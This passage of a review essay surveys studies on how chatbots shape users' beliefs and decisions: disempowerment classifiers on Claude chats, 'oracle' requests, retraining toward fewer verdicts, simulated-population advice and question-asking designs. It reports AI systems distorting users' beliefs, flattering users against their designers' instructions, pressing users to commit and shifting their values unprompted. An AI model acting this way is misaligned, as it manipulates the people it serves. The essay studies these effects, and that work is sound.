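Opus found signs of real distortion of beliefs more often, in 0.048% of conversations. Most of these users still held the false belief and expressed no regret.

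The study found no case in which Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgements. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because the criteria were strict. The user had to adopt a value from Claude, later disown it, and blame Claude for it, all in the same conversation. Opus was told to answer "unknown" if anything was unclear. The researchers also couldn't find a clear example to test the classifier on, so they don't know whether it would recognise one.

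Suppose Claude persuaded Mara that ambition matters more than family. If she kept the new view, she would have no reason to complain. If she rejected it a year later, she would be more likely to tell her sister than to reopen an old chat. But someone who sends a badly judged text may get an angry reply within minutes and go straight back to the chatbot. To use invented numbers, if Claude had distorted the values of 1,000 users that week and one in 1,000 of them returned to say so, the researchers could expect to find one case.

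### Why people approved of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 conversations from between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users had given a reply from Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions.

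Approval was below average when the conversation showed real distortion of value judgements or actions. This is partly true by definition, since the classifiers looked for regret. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The high approval is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may reveal a weakness in relying on short-term preferences, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. The ratings are poor evidence that users would endorse the answers on reflection. Users who leave ratings are unlikely to be typical, they never saw a less directive answer to compare, and they usually gave their ratings before they could know how the advice turned out.

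It matters for training, though, because developers use human preferences to build *preference models*, which score possible replies and so influence what a chatbot learns to say. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations. Picking replies by its scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

Whether a reply is disempowering can be debatable. In one example, a user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both possible replies recommend eating and then going back to the report. An automatic grader classed the blunter reply as disempowering, but not the other, which adds that the user knows their own situation best. The preference model scored the blunter reply higher, and a user in that situation might reasonably prefer it too.

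In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential also became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving ratings.

### Eight ways of asking

Sharma and colleagues rated what both the user and the chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues, in their study of oracle use, classified only what the user asked. They distinguish four things people want from a chatbot on subjective personal questions. For each, a person can ask for a finished answer, which is oracle use, or for help in reaching their own. This gives eight kinds of request, and Mara could make any of them.

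| What she wants | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | *Interpreter*: "Is my father trying to make me feel guilty?" | *Contextualizer*: "What might explain why he keeps ringing?" |
| To judge what is right | *Evaluator*: "Would it be selfish to go?" | *Deliberator*: "How might different people see this?" |
| To choose what to do | *Decision-maker*: "Should I take the post?" | *Strategist*: "What arrangements would let me take it?" |
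| To express herself | *Ghost-writer*: "Write to my father for me." | *Editor*: "Make my letter to him gentler." |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the messages into these roles or marked them as not applicable. Two expert annotators labelled 219 of the same messages and agreed with Gemini on 72% and 74% of them. They confirmed only 30% and 47% of its interpreter labels, but many of the rest belonged to another oracle role. Each annotator confirmed 78% of Gemini's oracle labels as a whole, so its total count of oracle requests is more reliable.

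Cheng and colleagues first applied the scheme to two public collections. They used 60,376 messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, choosing messages that seemed to contain something personal or subjective. ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, has 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent to various chatbots. In both collections, people asked for the finished answer more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand someone or judge what was right, but only about 45% of the time when they were choosing what to do.

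The 90% figure may reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions as much as it reflects dependence. People who wonder whether a friend is annoyed with them ask "Is she annoyed with me?", and hardly anyone asks for a list of possible interpretations. They may still treat the answer as one opinion among several.

Oracle requests did not become more common overall in WildChat, but their make-up changed. Requests for interpretations and evaluations made up a growing share of personal questions, while the share of requests for possible approaches shrank. In ThoughtTrace, men, people aged 34 or under and those who used AI at least weekly made oracle requests more often than others.

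### Fifty-two people's chat histories

Public collections of conversations may not show how people behave in private, so Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let people upload their full histories from ChatGPT or Claude. The tool labelled the messages and gave each person a report on their own use. The researchers received the labels and statistics but not the text. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified and 52 of those completed the study. To qualify, people needed, among other things, more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. The 52 participants had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026, including 30,645 subjective personal questions.

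The odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 20% to 63%. At a 40% yearly rise, someone whose personal questions were half oracle requests in one year would reach about 58% the next year and 66% the year after. The analysis compares people with themselves in earlier years, so the rise can't be due to heavier oracle users joining later.

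The total number of messages people sent to chatbots doubled each year, and oracle requests grew slightly faster, by a factor of about 2.3. The share of messages that were oracle requests stayed flat partly because people asked for less ghost-writing, and it grew when writing requests were left out.

The rise looks different within the two most common subjects, work and relationships. Over the last two years of the data, requests for evaluations, such as whether something was fair or sensible, became much more common in both subjects, but requests for decisions about what to do did not clearly increase in either.

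The study can't show why. The chatbots improved over the same years, and people may ask for more definite answers as the answers get better. People might also have learned that a short, blunt question still produces a useful discussion.

### What people thought they were asking

Before uploading anything, the donors ranked how they had used AI over the past six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. When an oracle role was in a donor's actual top three, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Decision-maker was the most common role in the messages but came third in the donors' own reports.

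Part of this gap may come from the survey's wording. It described the deliberator role as helping "get more information to make a judgment", while the classifier looked for requests to lay out considerations or perspectives. Someone who had looked up visa rules before deciding on a move could truthfully choose that option, but the classifier would label the message a factual question. This could help explain why donors ranked the deliberator role second even though it was second to last in their messages. It doesn't explain why they under-reported asking chatbots to decide for them, which the survey described plainly as "Decide what I should do."

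All but one of the donors treated the report as accurate in their written comments, and two-thirds expressed surprise. "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" one asked. Nineteen of the 52 said they wanted to make fewer oracle requests, seven wanted to use AI more or in new ways, and six didn't want to change anything.

This comes closer to testing reflective endorsement than a thumbs up does, because people judged a habit after seeing a record of it. But the report divided their messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Although the researchers chose simple wording and avoided mentioning harms, few people would be proud to find most of their messages in the first category. Neutral labels such as "asked for a recommendation" and "asked for options" might have produced fewer resolutions.

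Even with this wording, most donors didn't mention cutting down. When asked how an AI should handle such questions, 24 wanted it to balance giving direction equally with helping them reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help with reaching their own conclusion, and six leaned towards direction. One explained that they ask for decisions when they are under stress and work things out themselves again when life calms down. That person might well endorse the habit. Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether the donors who wanted to change did so.

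### Asking a machine and asking a person

People also ask their friends for verdicts, so a large number of oracle requests doesn't show that they treat chatbots differently. Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do with 520 people who were unsure about a real decision, such as whether to apply for a demanding job or contact a friend they had lost touch with. Each person discussed the decision over six to eight turns with a language model, which the researchers described as either an AI or another participant.

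Of the people who knew they were talking to an AI, 65% made at least one oracle request, compared with 51% of those who thought they were talking to a person. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages in the AI group and 11% in the other group.

However, the two groups' partners differed in their replies as well as their labels, because the researchers had told the supposed human to write like an ordinary participant. People may be less inclined to ask for a decision from a partner who chats casually than from one who writes like a consultant. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at each person's second message, sent after a single reply. The gap remained, at 17% against 8%, but one reply may be enough to influence what people ask. Giving both groups a model with identical instructions and changing only the label would show whether the label caused the gap, although participants might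 then doubt that the supposed human was real. Even in this version, 68 of the 254 people who were told their partner was human doubted it.

A chatbot's manner seems to affect how people ask for advice. Cheng and colleagues also analysed 95,405 messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Oracle requests made up 4.4% of messages to the neutral chatbot and about 5.5% of messages to each of the other two. A chatbot that takes sides, with or against the user, may encourage people to ask for its verdict. This result led the researchers to try retraining models to answer less like oracles.

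### From asking to acting

People who ask for a verdict don't necessarily follow it. In the 520-person experiment, people said which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Those who had made an oracle request shifted more on average, but people who are less sure of their view may both ask for more verdicts and change their minds more easily. Although the AI group made more oracle requests, its members changed their leanings no more than the others did.

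*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) also found that people can ask for advice without following it. Participants decided how much to donate and could change the amount after talking to an adviser. The type of advice they asked for had no significant link to how much they changed their donation. A donation is a much smaller matter than leaving a partner, so people may treat verdicts on larger questions differently.

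Transcripts also leave out most of what happens afterwards. Suppose Mara asked whether to take the post, was advised to go, and ended the chat with "thanks". She might have accepted the job that night, talked to her father for a month first, or turned it down because the recommendation made her realise that she wanted to stay. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they wouldn't have connected this chat to a later one in which she explained what she had done.

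The log also would not show whether going fitted her values. She might have mentioned her father in only one sentence because he mattered little to her or because she found it too painful to write more, and neither a classifier nor the chatbot could reliably tell which.

Cheng and colleagues suggest asking donors to label a sample of their messages with what they wanted and what happened next. The tool should choose the messages at random, since people would probably mostly remember advice that went very well or very badly. If it asked about 20 oracle requests from each of 200 donors, researchers would learn how often people did what the chatbot said, how often they had already decided, and how often they were only curious. Researchers could also ask whether people approved of having relied on the answer. They would still have no record of donors' values before the conversation, unless they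 recruited people first and collected their chats afterwards.

### Two ways of misjudging one's own reliance

The chat histories and the experiments both suggest that people misjudge their reliance on AI. In the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, people were bad at telling whether advice had changed their answer. People who donated their chat histories were bad at estimating how often they asked the chatbot for answers.

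Someone can be right about how often they ask a chatbot for a verdict and wrong about how much the answers influence them, or the reverse. Mara may correctly remember asking only once but not notice that the answer changed her mind. Her brother may believe he rarely asks, then find 40 such requests in last month's history, though he ignored nearly all the answers. A monthly report like the one the donors received would correct his mistake. To discover hers, Mara would need something to compare the advice with, such as a note of which way she was leaning before she asked.

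## Tests of chatbots designed to leave the judgement to the user

People who don't notice how much a chatbot influences them can't easily correct for it, so some researchers have tried changing how the chatbot answers. Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner affects how often people ask it for verdicts, and they also tried to make language models give fewer verdicts. They call a reply oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or wording for the user. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advising them to do one is oracular, even if the reply gives evidence. Encouraging them to reflect or describing what PhD programmes involve is not.

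By this definition, even a tentative recommendation backed by good reasons is oracular, though Mara could read one and still judge for herself. A chatbot that gives fewer oracular replies therefore doesn't necessarily leave more of the judgement to its users. Sharma and colleagues use a narrower category, directive advice that bypasses the user's judgement, such as "You should definitely leave this relationship".

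### Stating the user's goal, and retraining

Cheng and colleagues' simplest method was to add a description of the user's goal to each message. Across seven models, telling the model that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves made replies less oracular, while telling it that the user wanted an answer as quickly as possible made them more so. Telling it that the user wanted to build lasting understanding had mixed effects.

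The researchers also had models pick one of the three goals before replying. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the fast answer for 47% to 58% of messages, while four small open-weight models did so for at most 8%. This may help explain why the larger models' replies were more oracular to begin with. A general instruction to think about the user's long-term goals made little difference.

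The researchers also retrained the small models. They collected 6,821 oracular replies to questions from earlier studies and had Gemini write a less oracular reply to each question. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred reply in each pair. Retraining worked about as well as the prompts. Gemini also judged the results, which could exaggerate the improvement, but its labels agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators.

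Text stored in a chatbot's memory can have the opposite effect. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers planted a user preference in the memory of several models and gave them 20 scenarios involving a choice. The share of replies that named an option without explaining the trade-off rose from almost zero to 95% for a DeepSeek model and 80% for a Gemini model, but hardly changed for two other models. This was a side analysis, but it suggests that a prompt that works in a test could fail once a chatbot has stored information about its user.

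Cheng and colleagues also scored the replies with a reward model, which estimates how good a reply is, and the models that had become least oracular scored lowest. One reason is that the retrained models asked more clarifying questions. If the chatbot asks Mara who would look after her father, she has nothing to act on yet, but her answer may improve its next reply.

The researchers then showed 198 people ten pairs of replies each, with an original, oracular reply and a non-oracular one from the retrained model in every pair. One group chose the reply they preferred and picked the retrained model's 46% of the time, which is reliably less than half. The other group chose the reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and they picked the retrained model's 53.1% of the time. The two groups clearly differed, but 53.1% isn't reliably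 different from the 50% expected by chance.

Even people who were thinking about forming their own view chose the oracular reply nearly half the time. They may have found a verdict useful as something to react to, or the small models may not have been very good at helping people think. Participants were also judging replies to other people's questions and couldn't continue the conversation, so they never saw where a clarifying question might have led.

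### Showing what a population would say

In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that when a question about what someone ought to do has no ground truth, the main danger is that a model steers the user towards a conclusion. They propose *simulation-augmented generation* (SAGE), in which the model first picks a reference population that suits the question, which the user may be able to change. The model then simulates the judgements of members of that population and combines them into a reply. The reply also shows who was simulated and how representative the result is.

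Asking thousands of simulated people about every message would be slow and expensive. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) works out how a few could represent the rest. Suppose the model can simulate 1,000 nurses but has room for only ten answers to Mara's question. Each nurse gets one unit of voting weight, and an answer needs 100 units to make the list. At first, nurses can back only the answers they rate very highly, but the method gradually lowers the rating required. Whenever the backers of an answer have 100 unused units between them, the answer goes on the list and 100 units of their weight are used up.

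If 300 nurses all rate an unlisted answer highly, the method guarantees that at least three of the ten listed answers are each rated as highly by someone in that group. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an answer counts even if only one member approves of it. A working system would also have to predict which ten nurses to ask, to avoid simulating all 1,000 answers.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested their method on political questions and on personal conflicts from Reddit. The method represented the simulated people better than random selection or a standard clustering method did. The researchers didn't compare the answers with those of real people, and they leave combining the answers into one reply for future work.

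Simulated people can differ greatly from real ones. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered eight questions as 640 invented citizens, and their answers were on average 23 to 31 percentage points away from real opinion, depending on the model. No model got the direction of differences between demographic groups right in more than half of the comparisons. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports much smaller errors. Its simulations were off by about 4.5 points on new questions, while using the national figure gave an error of 5.6 points. Researchers can check such simulations against surveys, but there is unlikely to be a survey about a dilemma as specific as Mara's.

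Even if the simulation were perfect, someone would still have to choose whose views to show Mara. Nurses who have worked abroad might mostly tell her to go, while people who have cared for a dying parent might tell her to stay. The model chooses the first population, and many users would probably not change it. If Mara can change the population, she can also keep changing it until she finds one that agrees with her. Showing two populations side by side would at least make it obvious that the choice matters.

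The people a model simulates also have an interest in this. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or without being accountable for the result. The paper is about government policy, but nurses could object on the same grounds to a chatbot that gives personal advice in their name.

Majority views can also steer people. If Mara reads that seven in ten nurses would stay, she may feel as much pressure as if the chatbot had told her to stay. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared people's moral judgements with those of a group or an AI model. In the study's interviews, one participant who had disagreed wondered whether they had misunderstood the question. SAGE could list what the simulated people thought important and leave out how many favoured each option, but then Mara couldn't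 tell a common view from a rare one. A researcher could measure the pressure by showing everyone the same reasons but showing the numbers to only a random half.

### Asking questions instead of answering

Early evidence for having AI ask questions instead of giving answers came from tasks with known answers. In 2023, Danry and colleagues found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question. More recent trials, which tested questions about people's own plans, had less encouraging results.

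Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest answered nearly the same questions in an online form. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more options.

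More doubt can be a good result, since someone with a poor plan ought to doubt it. But the transcripts suggest that some of the doubt came from pressure to choose. Over the four days, the chatbot asked each person about ten times to settle on something. When people replied without choosing, it nearly always asked again. One participant, asked to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs, wanted to do both. The chatbot asked which they would realistically try first, and the participant guessed they would seek advice, maybe the following week. Commitments made after a second request were the weakest in the study.

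Participants who received more of these requests reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. The requests may not have caused this doubt, because undecided people also gave the chatbot more reason to ask again. Nepal and colleagues recommend limiting such requests and accepting when someone declines to decide. If Mara says she wants to speak to her father first, a chatbot that asks which way she is leaning "right now" interrupts her deliberation, even though it never gives an opinion.

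The chatbot also didn't behave as its designers intended. They had told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of the participants were never challenged. They had also told it not to validate everything automatically, but it praised or reassured people in about half its turns. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer can find out only by reading the conversations. Nepal and colleagues suggest having a second model write one counterargument per session, so that the developer can count how many users received one.

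Another chatbot that only asked questions left people fairly satisfied. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 people who were facing a major decision, such as whether to divorce, move abroad or care for a relative. Participants first wrote down their thoughts without help. The chatbot sorted these into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience, then asked about whatever the person had left out or barely explained. For example, someone considering a move abroad who wrote mostly about pay and visas might be asked how they feel about moving.

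A simpler chatbot had the same aims but kept no such record of what people had covered. Of those who used the full version, 72% said its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the simpler one. People might well need such help, since Tarvirdians and Chandrasegaran (2025) found in *Reflection Before Action* that people thought their unaided reflections were broader and deeper than systematic coding showed. But nobody in the *Reflecti-Mate* study had to reach a decision, so the study can't show whether the questions led to better decisions.

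Users of the simpler chatbot also wrote in more analytical terms and used fewer words about feelings than users of the other version. Word counts are a rough guide to how people think, but the difference is some evidence that a chatbot's questions can steer users' reasoning.

Questions may be more useful as preparation for talking to someone else. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 Americans discuss disputed policies in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups' discussions were about 0.3 standard deviations better than those of the writing groups or the video groups, and chatbot users reported more empathy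 for people who disagreed with them.

The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, though the researchers checked a sample of its scores against human ratings. The discussions were about public policy, so the result may not apply to families. Still, Mara has to talk to her father whatever she decides, and a chatbot that asked her how he might see the move might help her more than one that pressed her to decide that evening.

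### Neutral conversations that shift priorities

A chatbot can change what people care about even when it recommends nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 people to advise strangers on real dilemmas. Before advising on one dilemma, most of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to support people's reasoning without recommending an action or promoting any values. A control group instead read a fixed list of considerations from the same three models.

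Afterwards, everyone rated how important various values were to them. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, particularly achievement and power, relative to concern for others, tradition and security. The shift was moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and similar for all three chatbots. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people considered without a chatbot.

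The effect was brief, but this is only partly reassuring, because a half-hour shift is long enough to affect Mara's decision if she accepts the post straight after the conversation. She could easily guard against this by waiting until the next day. But Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots made people's advice more alike, so the shift may not have changed many decisions. The comparison can't show which format was closer to neutral, since the fixed list could have influenced people too.

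This result complicates the argument that these chatbots preserve users' deliberation. Someone could receive no verdict from the chatbot, weigh everything herself, and still decide by priorities she didn't have before the conversation. To detect this, a researcher would need to measure her values as well as her reasoning.

### Asking for the user's view first

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they accept a system's advice, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs on questions about replacing ingredients in meals, and found that the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), later results were mixed. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of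 violence.

Much of this research uses questions with known answers. *Thinking Twice* (2026), for example, let people answer two well-known brain teasers before consulting ChatGPT. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) came closer to personal decisions by asking people to choose investments. One assistant recommended changes, while another commented on people's reasoning after they had written it out. The first was better at suggesting investments people hadn't considered, and the second helped them find gaps in their own thinking. The researchers say that specific suggestions are easier to act on but leave less room for people's own reasoning.

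Mara might want both kinds of help. If she writes that she can't go because nobody else could look after her father at night, a chatbot that comments on her reasoning could ask whether she has looked for a night carer. But if she has never thought of asking the hospital for alternate months at home, she may need someone to suggest it.

Committing to an answer first doesn't reliably protect people from persuasion. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment in which older people judged two trolley dilemmas and then read an AI's argument against their judgement. About 32% reversed their answer in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case. In Wolff's study, only 15% of decisions changed after opposing advice. The two studies differ in their participants, dilemmas and arguments, so age may have little to do with the gap.

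Some of those reversals may have been good, since a counterargument can reveal a mistake. But a chatbot that asks for the user's view and then always argues against it would give people opposite advice depending only on which way they already leaned. Mara leans towards staying, so she would hear the case for going and might be talked out of a sound decision.

### Arguments on both sides

Presenting the case for each side avoids this problem, and Wolff's experiment suggests that a recommendation loses much of its influence when people also read an opposing one. Doing this fairly is still hard, because the chatbot has to decide which arguments are strong enough to include, and giving three points for each side may make a lopsided question look balanced. A balanced list would also be bad advice for someone in danger at home.

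A two-sided answer also usually assumes that there are only two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise to moral dilemmas, along with an option that changed the nature of the conflict. People consistently preferred the compromise. The paper also cites Di Nucci's 2013 finding that people become much less willing to divert the trolley once they hear of a third option, sacrificing themselves. Hearing of an option they don't have to take seems to change how people see the other two.

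Chatbots should not avoid this influence by never suggesting new options. In Mara's example, spending alternate months at home scored better than staying, with both sets of weights she used. But a compromise may appeal to her because it sounds reasonable, even if it would exhaust her and leave her father with a different carer every month. She should compare it with the original options as critically as she compared those with each other.

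A researcher could test two-sided advice by giving people who face a real decision either the case for one side or the cases for both, with one flawed argument in each case. The order of the two cases should be random. If people who read both cases noticed more of the flaws, and the order had little effect on their decisions, the format would be helping them judge.

### When people prefer the answer that decides

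All of these designs require more of users than a plain recommendation does, and users don't always welcome that. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Ten participants in the *Reflecti-Mate* study either complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said they had also expected advice. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, people preferred the oracular reply slightly more than half the time.

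One explanation is that people's immediate feedback is a poor guide to what helps them. That would also fit the high approval Claude's users gave to conversations with disempowerment potential. The rise from 46% to 53.1% when people thought about forming their own interpretation supports this explanation, because the kind of reply stayed the same and only the purpose changed.

The other explanation is that people often have good reason to want an answer, as Mara might after months of night shifts. They may also be right that a chatbot that leaves the judgement to them isn't much help. In the career trial, a form that costs almost nothing to run left people more settled than the chatbot did.

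We can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right, and each is probably true of some people. But the conflict seems smaller than it first appears. The split was 54% to 46%, so many people already preferred the reply without a verdict, even though it came from a small retrained model. People also don't necessarily follow the adviser they prefer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people preferred the AI's advice on how much of a £97 prize to give to charity, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave.

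Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and direct advice, though they worry about giving advice too early when the stakes are high. This seems better than leaving the choice to the model, because the larger models often responded as if people wanted a fast answer. It would also give users more say than a strict reading of OpenAI's rule against making personal decisions for them. Mara could ask for questions on the first evening and a frank opinion after speaking to her father.

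Researchers could use such a switch to learn which explanation applies to which people. They could ask people which kind of help they want, give a randomly chosen half the other kind, and a few weeks later show everyone both kinds of reply to their original question. If most of those who had asked for a verdict then wished they had received questions, their first choice was a poor guide to what they would later endorse. If they still wanted the verdict after seeing the questions, it would be hard to call their wish to defer a mistake.
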